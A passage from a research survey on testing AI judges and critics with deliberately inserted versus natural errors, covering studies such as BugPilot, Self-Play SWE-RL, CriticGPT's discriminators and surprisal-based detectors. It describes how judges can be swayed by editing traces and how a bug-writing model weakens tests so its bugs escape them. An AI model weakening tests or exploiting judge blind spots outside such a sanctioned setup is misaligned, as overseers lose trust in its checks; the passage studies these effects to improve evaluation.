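In *FORMALRX*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran checks like these on a large scale. They studied the translation of mathematics from ordinary language into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A translation can be valid Lean and still state the wrong theorem. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 gives 0, and a formula that relies on negative numbers changes its meaning.

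The team began with 17,825 translations it assumed were correct. It left out two popular collections because other researchers had found many mistakes in them. Claude Sonnet 4 then inserted errors from a list of 28 types, which produced about 70,000 candidates.

About a fifth of these failed to compile. The team discarded them because a judge could reject them without understanding any mathematics, which left 56,673. A model then compared each altered translation with the original and relabelled the error. This step removed another 7%, leaving 52,521.

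Claude Sonnet 4 also did this labelling, so if it misunderstands a type of error when inserting it, it may well misunderstand it in the same way when checking. A separate manual check is more reassuring, as it found that 98% of 200 items were correctly labelled. Even so, a 2% error rate would leave about 1,000 wrong labels in the full set.

Most of this material is for training a model to diagnose errors, where a few wrong labels do little harm. Wang and colleagues held back 7,030 items as a test. About three-quarters of the translations in it are wrong, which makes some of the results look better than they are. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached an F1 of 0.858 at telling correct translations from wrong ones, but a judge that called every translation wrong would score about 0.857. DeepSeek-V3.2 almost did this, flagging 99.8% of the wrong translations and nearly all of the correct ones.

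### Bugs that nobody asked for

All these methods produce errors deliberately. A tester can instead give a model a genuine task that it will probably get wrong, and keep the failures. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) did this with software in *BugPilot*. They asked an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to invent a new feature for an existing program and add it without breaking anything. If one of the program's existing tests then failed, they kept the result as a bug. In one of their examples, the agent makes large changes to several files to add a token-counting feature, and a test fails in a seemingly unrelated part of the program.

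A bug like this is a natural error if the agent was trying to write working code. However, the team's diagram of the method shows that when a change breaks nothing, the agent is told to keep changing the code until the tests fail. A bug that appears only after that instruction is hardly a natural error, and the published results combine both kinds in one set.

For comparison, the team told the same kind of agent to insert bugs deliberately. It then measured how often three models could repair bugs from each source. It also included two older collections, one that undoes changes from the history of real programs and one that breaks code with rules and model rewrites:

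| Source of the bugs | Repaired by Claude Sonnet 4 | Repaired by GPT-4o | Repaired by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undone changes from real programs (R2E-Gym) | 63.5% | 32.8% | 68.7% |
| Rules and model rewrites (SWE-smith) | 65.9% | 29.4% | 77.5% |
| Agent told to insert a bug | 54.6% | 13.4% | 67.8% |
| Agent adding a feature | 41.4% | 18.5% | 53.4% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, the bugs from added features were 13 or 14 points harder than the deliberate ones, which seems to support the idea that deliberate errors are easier. But for GPT-4o the deliberate bugs were harder, although Sonwane and colleagues write in their summary that the feature bugs were hardest for all three models.

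The feature bugs also come in much larger changes, averaging 4,376 tokens and 4.2 files, compared with 435 tokens and 1.3 files for deliberate bugs. A model has about ten times as much new code to search, which could explain the difference in difficulty even if both kinds of bug were equally natural. The deliberate bugs are closer in size to SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software problems, where the average is 394 tokens and 1.2 files.

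The instructions for deliberate bugs were also unusual. They called for bugs that nobody could reliably find by reading the code, and nearly all their examples involved data that several parts of a program share and change. Most of the deliberate bugs were of roughly that kind. Sonwane and colleagues conclude that deliberate insertion produces less varied bugs, but different instructions might have produced more variety.

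Repairing a bug is also a different task from detecting one. The models were told that a bug existed and given a written report of its symptoms, while a judge has to decide whether anything is wrong. A failing test shows only the symptom, so before testing a critic on the feature bugs, somebody would have to find the cause of each failure among some 400 added lines, and much of the convenience of inserting errors would be lost.

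The team's other evidence comes from training. The team took a 32-billion-parameter model it had already trained to repair bugs and trained it further on successful repairs from one source at a time. Before this further training, the model solved 49.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. It still solved 49.9% after training on repairs of the deliberate bugs, but 51.9% after the feature bugs, and 50.7% and 50.5% after the two older collections.

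The two-point gain is small, about ten problems on a test of 500, although the scores are averages of three runs. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the same further training on feature bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%. Reinforcement learning on those bugs raised it to 42.2%. The results suggest that feature bugs may be slightly better training material for a large enough model, but they don't show whether feature bugs are harder for a judge to detect.

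Sonwane and colleagues point out that the method may stop working as models improve, because a strong enough agent will add the feature without breaking anything. They suggest letting the weaker model being trained produce the bugs. This would work for testing a judge only if the judge is meant to check models of about that strength.

### Training a model to write bugs

McAleese and colleagues recognised that their contractors' bugs were quite different from natural ones, and suggested training models to insert subtle and more realistic errors. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a model to insert bugs, though to make it better at repairing software rather than to test judges. A single model plays two roles, breaking a working program in one and trying to repair the damage in the other.

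The bug writer also has to weaken the program's tests so that the bug escapes them, as real bugs often do. An automated check then confirms that the bug makes some of the original tests fail and that the weakened tests miss at least part of the damage. It also restores each changed file separately and rejects the bug unless every restoration makes at least one failing test pass. This is a good way to make sure each file in a large change contributes to the bug, though it can't show that every line does.

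The bug writer's reward depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed. If s is between 0 and 1, the reward is

1 − 1.8s.

A bug that the model repairs in one attempt out of ten gets a reward of 0.82, and one that it repairs half the time gets 0.1. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the reward is −0.8, and a bug that fails the checks gets −1. The reward is therefore highest for bugs that are difficult but possible to repair. This is a much stricter version of OpenAI's rule that a critic should miss a bug at least once in three attempts.

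Wei and colleagues found that the stricter reward produced a model only slightly better at repairing software than one trained with a reward that just checked whether the bug was valid. They suspect that a single noisy number gives the bug writer too little information about what made a bug difficult.

The instructions made more difference. When the team only asked for bugs, the model settled into trivial one-line changes, such as turning `var = 0` into `var = 1`, and learned least from repairing them. It learned more when told to delete substantial pieces of code while keeping the program running, and most from a mixture of deletions and reversals of past changes to the program.

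These bugs would need more work before anyone could use them to test judges. The reward is for bugs that are hard to repair, but such bugs can be easy to notice. A reader may see at once that a whole function is missing and still need an hour to rewrite it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that deletions look less natural than bugs in real projects.

They partly make up for this by reusing failed repairs. When the model tries to fix a bug and the tests still fail, the team keeps the resulting program as a new bug. The mistakes in the repair are natural errors, because the model was trying to write correct code. But the original bug was inserted, and some of it may remain, so a tester who wanted only the natural errors would have to separate the two by hand.

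## Testing whether inserted errors give themselves away

The suspicion that inserted errors are easier to find because they read unnaturally is right only if three things are true. First, insertion must leave a mark, meaning some difference between edited and unedited responses apart from the error itself. Second, the judge must be able to detect that mark. Third, the judge's verdict must depend on the mark, so that it would miss more of the errors if the mark weren't there. If any of these is false, a high score on inserted errors must have some other explanation.

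*RTLReviewBench* (2026) found inserted errors easier to catch than natural ones in hardware designs, but *RXSynth* (2026) found almost no difference in Java programs, so there isn't always a gap to explain. Where there is one, separate tests are needed for whether a judge can recognise inserted errors and whether this affects its verdict, because a judge could recognise a clumsy sentence and still ignore it when deciding whether the answer is right.

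### Whether insertion leaves a mark

The simplest test is to ask people whether the errors stand out. *Beyond Imitation* inserted 1,164 contradictions into conference papers and had raters read 50 of them. The raters said 34% didn't fit coherently with the surrounding sentences, but only 8% sounded obviously AI-written.

The 34% is hard to interpret. A contradiction disagrees with the text around it, so a rater who notices the error may call the passage incoherent for that reason alone. The paper makes a similar point, that a contradiction written by a person might also disrupt the flow. And because the audit covered only contradictions, it can't show how many untouched paragraphs the same raters would have called incoherent. (Conference papers aren't always a pleasure to read.)

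A study of beginners' programming mistakes got almost the opposite result. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write wrong solutions to 37 exercises, each with one mistake a student might make. Two annotators then read 401 programs without knowing whether the model or a real student had written each one. They judged 164 of the model's 196 programs (83.7%) to be human work. They also rated the model's errors more plausible than the students', averaging 4.27 out of 5 against 3.78.

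The study calls the two kinds of error indistinguishable, but it doesn't report how often the annotators recognised the real students' programs as human. If that figure was also about 84%, they couldn't tell the difference, but if it was 99%, they could to some extent. *SWE-Synth* (2025) reports both figures for a similar test, in which eleven Python programmers made 377 judgements. They judged 55% of the synthetic bugs and 65% of the real bugs to be real. The ten-point difference suggests that the synthetic bugs were slightly recognisable, although with so few judgements it could easily be chance.

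The invented student errors seemed more plausible than the real ones because errors scored higher on the annotators' scale if they looked like a single recognisable misconception, which is what Keramati and colleagues had asked the model to produce. About 68% of the invented errors were faulty conditions or boundary mistakes, such as running a loop once too often, compared with 37% of the real ones. Another 28% of the real errors fitted none of the named categories, compared with 7% of the invented ones. Many of the students who made these uncategorised errors had chosen the wrong approach altogether or made several mistakes at once.

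Inserted errors can therefore be too tidy as well as too odd. No reader could spot this in a single program, because each program looks natural and the problem is in the mix of errors across programs. But a judge that always checks conditions and loop limits would do better on the inserted errors than on real ones. Asking raters whether an error looks natural won't reveal the problem, since the tidiest errors get the best ratings.

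Some insertions are odd enough for anybody to notice. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates the realism of bugs inserted into machine-learning code from 1 to 5. The bugs rated 1 are open sabotage, with false justifications in the code comments. One of the most realistic bugs returns the order in which items would be sorted when the task needs each item's rank, a mix-up an honest programmer could easily make. A tester can improve a set like this with little effort by dropping the lowest-rated bugs.

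*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports finding no evidence that experts can reliably tell its inserted bugs from natural ones. *WitnessGym* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models had trouble distinguishing inserted bugs from historical ones in blind comparisons.

*HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for catching fabricated citations, compared real and synthetic fabrications on title length, number of authors and year. It found no significant difference for six of nine types, and in the other three the main difference was that the synthetic citations had about one more author. It doesn't call the two sources equivalent, because a test can also find no significant difference when it has too few examples to detect one. A tester who wants to claim that inserted errors don't give themselves away should first decide how large a difference would matter, and then collect enough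 items to show that the actual difference is smaller.

### Whether a model can pick the mark up

A model may notice marks that people miss. To find out, a tester can train a *discriminator*, a classifier that learns to separate responses with inserted errors from untouched ones. McAleese and colleagues did this with the bugs that OpenAI's contractors had put into ChatGPT's code. For each piece of code, the discriminator outputs a probability p that the code is good. Training minimises the log-loss, which is

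−ln p for good code, and −ln(1 − p) for bad code.

If half the code is bad, a discriminator that has learned nothing does best by answering 0.5 every time, which gives an average loss of 0.69. The team added a large amount of other good and bad code to the training data to make its discriminators as strong as possible. Small models were still poor at identifying which code the contractors had edited, but performance improved smoothly as the models got larger.

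The small models' failure is good evidence against crude marks, such as a contractor always deleting comments near a bug, because even a small model should learn to spot those. The larger models' success is harder to interpret, because they may be better at noticing traces of the contractor's editing, or they may just understand code better and find the bugs. Every edited program in this test contained a bug, so even a perfect discriminator wouldn't prove that insertion had left any mark besides the bug itself.

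A discriminator has also had training that judges don't get. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models notice changes to a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The models detected changes with only very modest accuracy and struggled to identify what had changed. They did about as well with another model's reasoning as with their own. This makes it less likely that judges routinely detect tampering. But a judge could still rate an edited response lower because of how it reads, without detecting the edit.

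Another approach is to measure how odd the edited words are. *Surprisal* is a measure of how improbable a model finds a word, or more exactly a token, given everything before it:

s = −ln p(token | preceding text).

A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.9. In the file-opening function from earlier, the inserted error replaces `full` with `path`. The surprisal of `path` may well be low, because it is the function's argument and programmers often check it at that point.

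*Trust but Verify* (2026) tested whether an outside detector could find inserted errors by flagging tokens with high surprisal. The detector served as a comparison in a paper mainly about diffusion language models, which can revise text they have already written. The inserted errors were wrong tokens chosen to be plausible after the preceding text. The detector found between 0.3% and 7.6% of them, and its false alarm rate reached 10.4% because it flagged words that were rare but correct.

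Since these errors had low surprisal by design, the result doesn't show how surprising inserted errors usually are. It does show that a tester can insert errors that don't have high surprisal. A diffusion model trained on such errors found 35% of them, with a false alarm rate of 1.3%. The paper suggests that the model succeeds because it can also compare a word with the text after it. If so, it finds the errors through inconsistency, as we'd want a judge to do.

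High surprisal doesn't prove that an error was inserted either. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) examined real bugs from ten Java projects and found that faulty code was more surprising to a language model than other code, and became less surprising once programmers had fixed it. Some methods for inserting bugs favor improbable edits, while others favor natural ones. *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better* (2016) ranks the least probable edits first, because improbable code is more often faulty. *μBERT* (2022) hides a piece of code and has a model predict what should go there, which is meant to produce natural edits, because unnatural ones often cause crashes that are trivial to detect.

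A tester looking for a mark should therefore compare the surprisal of inserted errors with that of natural errors, not with that of correct text. The 2015 study covers bugs written by people, and errors by language models may be different. When a model writes a wrong answer, it mostly picks tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its mistakes should have low surprisal for that model and probably for closely related models. A person's edit to the same answer may have high surprisal. If this mark matters, it should matter most when people tamper with a model's answer and a judge from the same model family evaluates the result.

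The result also depends on which tokens a tester measures. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) swaps a word in a model's answer while the model is still writing, then measures surprisal. It leaves out the swapped word because the model didn't choose it, so it measures how much the edit disturbs what the model writes next, not how odd the edit itself looks.

### Whether the verdict rests on the mark

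A judge can accept work that contains an obvious inserted error. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) took 13,472 programs written by a model and added one extra bracket to some of them, which stops a program from running. With the bracket in about 60% of the programs, the share that the judge accepted fell from 84% to 69%. When the test also required valid syntax, the share fell from 84% to 34%. If the judge treated the untouched programs as it had before, it must have accepted about 59% of the programs with the bracket.

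This judge was already lenient. Given 32 attempts at each problem, it accepted at least one for 96% of the problems, but only 43% of the problems had an attempt that passed the tests. The bracket might have affected a stricter judge more. Still, the result shows that we can't assume a judge uses a mark just because it is easy to see.

Some marks of insertion do change verdicts, even when the inserted text contains no error. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) inserted true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning that judges saw with each answer. Nearly all the judges became more likely to call the answer wrong. When the inserted statements were false, the judges rejected answers even more often.

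An irrelevant fact in the middle of an argument is much more obvious than any trace a careful contractor would leave, so the effect may be smaller in a well-made test set. Still, the study shows that oddness alone can change a verdict. *RM-Bench* (2024) similarly found that most reward models did no better than chance at choosing the right response when the one with weaker content was better presented.

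The most useful evidence about critics comes from OpenAI's discriminators. McAleese and colleagues looked at the 10% of cases in which their largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. When the discriminator rates a tampered program as almost certainly fine, whatever mark it normally relies on must be missing or misleading. Critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of these cases, far more than they would have if they depended entirely on the same mark.

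This result doesn't rule out that marks help critics find bugs. The team doesn't give a matching figure for the other 90% of cases, so we can't tell how far detection fell when the discriminator failed. Even a large fall would be ambiguous, because bugs that fool a discriminator may also be harder to find. The critics could also be using a different mark from the one the discriminator uses. Some of the 54% may come from critiques that list many possible problems.

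The team was instead interested in how much of a model's knowledge about a flaw reaches people. Saunders and colleagues had proposed measuring this by comparing discriminators with critics. Since critics so often succeeded where the discriminator failed, McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not a good enough way to measure a model's knowledge.

The 54% is more reassuring about critics than about judges. A judge only has to say that a response is wrong, and might do so because a sentence reads strangely, whereas a critic has to describe the bug well enough for a contractor to match it to the reference error. An odd line could draw the critic's attention to the right place, but the critic would still have to work out what was wrong.

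### Harmless edits as a control

In all these tests, inserting an error also means editing the original, so a judge could be reacting to the error or to the edit. The solution is to make harmless edits by the same method. In the file-opening function, a contractor could change `open(full, "r")` to `open(full)`, which does the same thing because Python opens files for reading by default. If a model inserts the errors, it can also rewrite the same passage under almost the same instructions, except that it is told to keep the meaning.

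The tester can then train a discriminator to separate harmlessly edited responses from untouched ones. Neither set contains inserted errors, so if the discriminator succeeds, the editing must have left traces that a model can detect. If the judge also flags the harmlessly edited responses more often than the untouched ones, the editing itself is affecting its verdicts.

Suppose a judge flags responses at these invented rates:

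| | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% (untouched) | 25% (harmless edit) |
| Wrong | 55% (natural error) | 85% (inserted error) |

The judge flags inserted errors 30 percentage points more often than natural ones. It also flags harmless edits 15 points more often than untouched answers, so editing alone makes a flag more likely. If editing adds the same 15 points when the answer is wrong, signs of editing explain half of the 30-point gap, and without them the judge would flag 70% of the inserted errors.

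But a mark adds nothing when the judge would have flagged the response anyway, and this judge flags most of the inserted errors. Suppose instead that the mark and the error each give the judge an independent chance of flagging the response. Among correct responses, editing reduces the share that pass from 90% to 75%, or to five-sixths of what it was. The 15% of inserted errors that pass are then five-sixths of the share that would pass without the mark:

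0.15 ÷ (5/6) = 0.18.

The judge would flag 82% of the unmarked errors, and the mark explains only 3 of the 30 points. The same four flag rates therefore support different conclusions, depending on how we assume the judge combines its reasons. On either assumption, at least half of the gap has another cause. The inserted errors may, for example, be more severe or of a kind this judge checks for.

The control can also miss an effect. If an odd phrase makes the judge read more carefully, the judge will find the error in a wrong response and nothing in a correct one. The harmless edits would then not increase flags, even though the odd phrasing was helping the judge find errors. To check for this, a tester can have a model reword the whole response while keeping the error, so that the edited part no longer stands out, and see whether the detection rate falls.

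These tests need a fair number of responses. With 100 untouched answers and 100 harmless edits, the 15-point difference in the example has a margin of error of about 10 points.

Harmless edits also have to be as large as the harmful ones. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested how small changes to descriptions of patients, such as swapping the patient's gender, affect a model's answers. It compared each change with a paraphrase that altered about as many tokens. Against this baseline, only a switch to colourful language had a significant effect, and only on a small Llama model. The paper warns that this effect is exaggerated, because the paraphrases for some larger changes came out smaller than intended. Similarly, if a tester inserts an error by rewriting a whole paragraph, but the harmless edit only moves a comma, the tester will blame the error for much of the effect of the rewriting.

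Another partial safeguard is to rewrite the correct answer as well as the wrong one. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) starts with a paraphrase of the correct answer, then has a model replace more and more of its facts with plausible false ones. Because all the versions have been rewritten, a judge can't identify the wrong ones just by detecting a rewrite. But the wrong versions have still had an extra round of editing, and the only way to tell whether that matters is to give the correct paraphrase a similar edit that introduces no errors.

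Even without harmless edits, testers should at least report false alarms on untouched responses. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, started with 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step. In each one, a model replaced a step from the middle with a plausible but illogical version. Three judges then saw the steps up to that point and had to say whether the last one followed. They also did this with the original step in place:

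| Judge | Flagged altered steps | Flagged original steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 71.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 65.1 points |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 81.6 points |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest detection rate but comes last once we subtract false alarms. In a second test, the judges read complete solutions and looked for the faulty step. They reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40% to 55% of the originals.

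These false alarms come from untouched steps, so they can't show whether the judges react to rewriting. Mittal and Arike argue that the altered steps contain real breaks in logic and not just surface oddities, because the instructions asked for specific logical faults, the detection rate varied with the type of edit, and all three judges caught about 80% of the altered steps. This is good evidence that the errors are real, but the rewriting may also have left signs that the judges noticed. If every altered step had an obvious sign of rewriting, we would also expect all three judges to catch most of them. Having the same model rewrite the 450 original steps without changing their meaning would help show whether the judges react to the rewriting itself.

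### Right and wrong answers by different authors

A judge can find similar clues in a test with only natural errors if the right and wrong answers have different authors. The mathematics part of *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test of reward models, pairs human-written reference solutions with wrong solutions generated by a version of GPT-4. The errors are natural because the model made them while attempting the problems. But a reward model could choose correctly by preferring the human style, without checking the mathematics.

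The difference in style is large. *AceMath* (2024) says that human-written solutions are typically shorter and less detailed than machine-written ones, and suggests that this may partly explain why scores on these pairs exceed 95%. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes a related concern, that the correct solutions consistently have fewer steps.

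A later benchmark, RewardMATH, has GPT-4 rewrite each correct solution, so that models write both the right and the wrong answers. According to *AceMath*, most reward models score about 30% or lower on it. RewardMATH also has a harder format, with nine wrong solutions to each right one instead of a single wrong one. If a reward model scores the right solution above any one wrong solution with probability p, and the nine comparisons are independent, it will score the right solution above all nine with probability p⁹. A score of 30% then corresponds to a p of about 87%. The true p is probably lower, because the comparisons aren't independent and a correct solution that gets a low score will tend to lose several of them. Even so, much of the fall from 95% may come from the change in format.

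*RewardBench 2* (2025) also moved to answers written by models, with one correct and three incorrect for each mathematics problem. JudgeBench goes further by taking both answers in a pair from the same model. When contractors edit bugs into ChatGPT's code, signs of a human author suggest that the answer is wrong, whereas in RewardBench they suggest that it is right. A judge that generally prefers human writing would therefore score higher on RewardBench and lower on the edited code, without being any better or worse at finding errors.

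Before running any judge, a tester can look for simple marks of this kind by measuring how well a trivial rule does. If always choosing the shorter solution picks the right answer 80% of the time, a score of 85% is very little evidence that a judge can recognize errors. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* ran a similar check on programs from a model that training had damaged. Checking only whether each program was valid code distinguished them from the original model's programs with a score of 83%, where 50% would mean no separation.

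## Comparing detection rates on the two kinds of error

Suppose a judge catches 85% of inserted errors and 55% of natural ones, and the tester has ruled out traces of editing as the reason. The gap could still arise mostly because the natural set contains more errors of types that are hard to detect. Detection rates vary widely by type even among errors that a single program inserted. In the hospital records test by Ghafouri, most judges flagged every lookup for the wrong patient but only 35% of the misreported values.

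### What should be the same in both sets

A fair comparison uses the same task and author model for both sets of responses, and matches the sets on error type, severity, and number of errors per response. It also measures the judge's false alarm rate on each set.

The mix of types alone can decide the result. The benchmark's own marker caught 91% of Ghafouri's 416 inserted faults. It missed all 38 skipped checks, so it must have caught practically everything else. If half of the faults had been skipped checks, it would have scored about 50%. Skipped checks are also what the agents did by themselves: they account for all nine errors that the rule-based checker flagged in 587 unaltered runs. (The marker had accepted all 587 runs, so it was bound to have missed those nine.)

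The same thing happens outside language models. *HalluGen* (2025) trained a small image network to spot false detail in restored images, using only inserted errors. The network's score was how often it rated a random faulty image as more suspicious than a random sound one. It scored 0.91 on inserted detail that contradicted the original measurement, 0.77 on inserted detail consistent with it, and 0.73 on real errors. The score on real errors was 0.11 below the average for the two inserted types, but only 0.04 below the score for the harder type. Most of the 0.11 gap could therefore be due to the type of error rather than to whether it was real or inserted.

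The number of errors can tilt a comparison the other way. If a judge has a chance d of noticing each error, and the errors are independent, it will notice at least one of n errors with probability

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

If a judge has an independent 30% chance of detecting each error, it will flag 30% of responses that contain one error and 88% of those that contain six. Natural sets often have several errors per response (the agent runs in TRAIL average nearly six), while testers usually insert one. A judge could therefore score higher on natural errors just because each response contains more of them.

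The rule for matching a finding to the reference error also has to stay the same. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) examine this for hallucinations, which are fluent statements that the evidence doesn't support. In one of their examples, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, names or whole sentences.

Exact matching understates detection of natural errors in particular. Belikova and Rykov took 154 model outputs that several people had annotated, and scored each person's markings against the majority of the others. The average F1 was 0.29 when markings had to match the reference boundaries exactly, and 0.65 when they got credit for overlapping characters. Even a human annotator would appear to do badly under the exact rule, because people disagree about where a natural error starts and ends. An inserted error has definite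 boundaries, since the tester knows which words changed, so a critic could in principle score 1.

The false alarm rates need to match as well. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested a detector on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers, in which annotators had found 20 genuine hallucinations. The detector caught all 20, but it also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, or about 250, so only one flag in 14 was right. With only 20 errors, a detector with a true detection rate of 86% would catch them all about 5% of the time. We can learn little from the 100% detection rate about whether these natural errors were easier to detect than inserted ones unless we know how the detector does on both at the same false alarm rate.

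### When inserted bugs are the harder ones

Inserted errors are usually expected to be easier to detect than natural ones, and *RTLReviewBench* found that they were for hardware designs. In the CriticGPT study, the inserted bugs were harder to detect, at least for people.

McAleese and colleagues compare the two test sets in an appendix. Raters more often judged contractors' critiques comprehensive when the program came from *Human Detected Bugs*, and the bugs in *Human Inserted Bugs* got higher severity ratings. Both differences are unsurprising given how OpenAI collected the bugs.

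Somebody had already caught every bug in *Human Detected Bugs*, and this selection can make a large difference. Suppose that reviewers catch 60% of one half of a model's bugs and 10% of the other half. A reviewer who looks at a random bug catches it 35% of the time. If we keep only bugs that one reviewer has already caught, six out of seven come from the easier half, and a second reviewer will catch 53%. In general, if catch rates have an average of m and a variance of v, this selection raises the average to

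m + v/m.

For the inserted bugs, OpenAI asked contractors to write ones that a critic would miss at least once in three attempts. If the critic catches the same bugs as often as people do, this rule lowers the average catch rate in our example from 35% to 32%. The rule lowers the average more when the critic is strong. With catch rates of 90% and 50%, selection by reviewers raises the average from 70% to 76%, while the contractors' rule lowers it to 59%. The real effect may be larger, because a contractor whose bug failed the check had to think of a subtler one.

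The comparison holds the task constant, and ChatGPT wrote the underlying programs in both sets. But the detected bugs were milder, which could explain some of their apparent ease. A critique that misses a mild bug may still get a good rating for comprehensiveness, whereas missing a serious bug ruins the critique.

The number of bugs may differ as well. Some of the ChatGPT answers that contractors edited presumably contained natural bugs already, and a comprehensive critique of such a program has to cover both the natural and the inserted bugs. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how hard the inserted bug was to find by itself.

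These differences also make it difficult to compare critics with people. Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones only 63% of the time on detected bugs. That could mean that the models did worse on natural errors. It could equally mean that people did better, since the detected bugs are ones that people are good at catching. (CriticGPT had also trained mostly on inserted bugs.)

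The appendix shows that inserted errors aren't necessarily easy to detect. This doesn't mean that natural errors are easier in general, because *Human Detected Bugs* leaves out every bug the original raters missed, and those could be harder to detect than any a contractor would think of.

### Radiology reports

*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that compare a radiology report with a reference report and count the clinically significant errors. One dataset, RadEval, has three candidate reports for each of 148 chest X-rays, with expert counts of each type of error. The other, RaTE-Eval, covers nine kinds of scan but has only an overall expert score for each report, so the team had GPT-4.1 insert errors into that dataset's reference reports.

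Each altered report contained one, two or three errors of a single type. In some reports, GPT-4.1 added false findings, such as a fracture that the reference doesn't mention, and in others it removed real ones. GPT-4.1 also checked whether each change was medically plausible, and an expert who read 100 of the altered reports found six implausible.

On the experts' errors, most of the judges overcounted when a report had fewer than six errors and undercounted when it had more. On the inserted errors, they found most of the false findings but undercounted missing findings whenever there was more than one.

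The team also measured how well the judges' counts ranked the reports, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. With the experts' errors, the judges scored between 0.52 and 0.59 for both false and missing findings. With inserted errors, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings and 0.74 or 0.75 for missing ones, depending on the prompt.

This comparison controls for more than most, because it considers only clinically significant errors and lets us compare false findings with false findings. It looks like good evidence that inserted errors are easier to detect, but the judge has a large advantage on them that has nothing to do with unnatural writing. The altered report is a copy of the reference with a few changes, so a judge can find the errors by looking for places where the two texts differ. A candidate report in RadEval may describe the same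 X-ray in quite different words throughout, so the judge has to work out which differences matter.

It's more surprising that judges undercounted omissions even with this advantage. Perhaps they counted two missing sentences about related findings as a single omission. A tester who inserted only false findings would have overestimated these judges.

The pattern in the natural errors is also partly statistical. Experts sometimes miscount, and they are more likely to have missed an error when their count for a report is unusually low. A judge that counts correctly will then seem to overcount. The reverse happens with unusually high counts. Inserted errors have much less of this problem because the tester knows how many there are.

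A correct count also doesn't mean that the judge found the right errors. If an expert lists two errors, and the judge finds one of them and invents another, the counts agree. We therefore can't get detection rates from these results without matching each finding to a reference error.

### One set of labels for both sources

*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. It studies optimisation problems, in which a model turns the description of a problem, such as scheduling deliveries, into equations and then into code that finds the best solution. An answer can have the right final value and still contain an error. For example, if the description requires exactly two depots and the model writes "at most two", the best solution may use two anyway. For some models, up to 31.1% of the answers with a correct final value contained such an error.

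The team built sets of 484 correct answers, 1,266 answers with inserted errors, and 6,292 answers written by models and labelled by experts. The correct answers give a false alarm rate. The team used one list of 83 error types throughout, so inserted and natural errors of the same type can be compared.

Li and colleagues used the sets to compare a single AI agent with a team of specialist agents. The team raised fewer false alarms on correct answers and did better on both inserted and natural errors, so in this comparison the error source didn't change which detector was better. It's harder to say whether inserted errors were easier to detect, because the main measures differ. For answers with one inserted error, the measure was whether the detector's top finding pointed to the right place, while for natural errors it was whether the detector found them at all.

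Inserted and natural errors also differ in their mix of types. The team inserted the types that experts could construct convincingly, while models make some types of error very often and others hardly ever. A tester could adjust for this by calculating a detection rate for each type and weighting it by how often that type occurs naturally, but this can't help with types that nobody managed to insert.

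### Errors that the judge would make too

Even with all of this matched, natural errors could be harder to find because of where they occur. A model makes many of its mistakes on questions that are hard for it, and the same questions may be hard for a judge with similar training. Testers can insert an error anywhere, and they usually put it into an answer that the model got right.

Suppose an author model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The judge would also get 800 right, but the two models have similar weaknesses, so the judge would get 740 of the author's 800 right and only 60 of the other 200. A tester inserts errors into the 800 correct answers. If the judge notices an error only when it could have answered the question itself, it gets these results:

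| | Inserted errors (800) | Natural errors (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge shares the author's weaknesses | 92.5% found | 30% found |
| Judge's weaknesses are unrelated | 80% found | 80% found |

The two detection rates differ by more than 60 points in the first row, even if every inserted error reads perfectly naturally. The gap disappears in the second row, although the judge is no better at answering questions.

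Real judges differ somewhat from this example. They can notice a contradiction in an answer to a question they couldn't have solved, and some natural errors are chance slips that the same model would avoid on another attempt. But results on JudgeBench make the example plausible. GPT-4o picked the right response about as often as it could answer the question itself, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost 20 points lower on pairs made from its own responses than on pairs made from GPT-4o's.

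This explanation also predicts something different from the suspicion about style. If inserted errors are easy because they read oddly, rewording them should make them harder. If they are easy because they fall on easy questions, rewording won't help, but the gap should shrink when the tester inserts errors into answers to questions that the author often gets wrong. It should also shrink with a judge from a different model family, provided that family has different weaknesses. (Models from different companies train on much of the same text, so this isn't guaranteed.)

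### Models shown their own mistakes

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models correct an error less often when it appears to be their own. He put the same wrong statement either in the user's message, which the model then answered, or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Since the wording is identical, a difference in correction rates can't come from the style or difficulty of the error.

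For each model, Tsui compared how often it reached the right answer in the two versions:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate in own turn ÷ success rate in user's turn).

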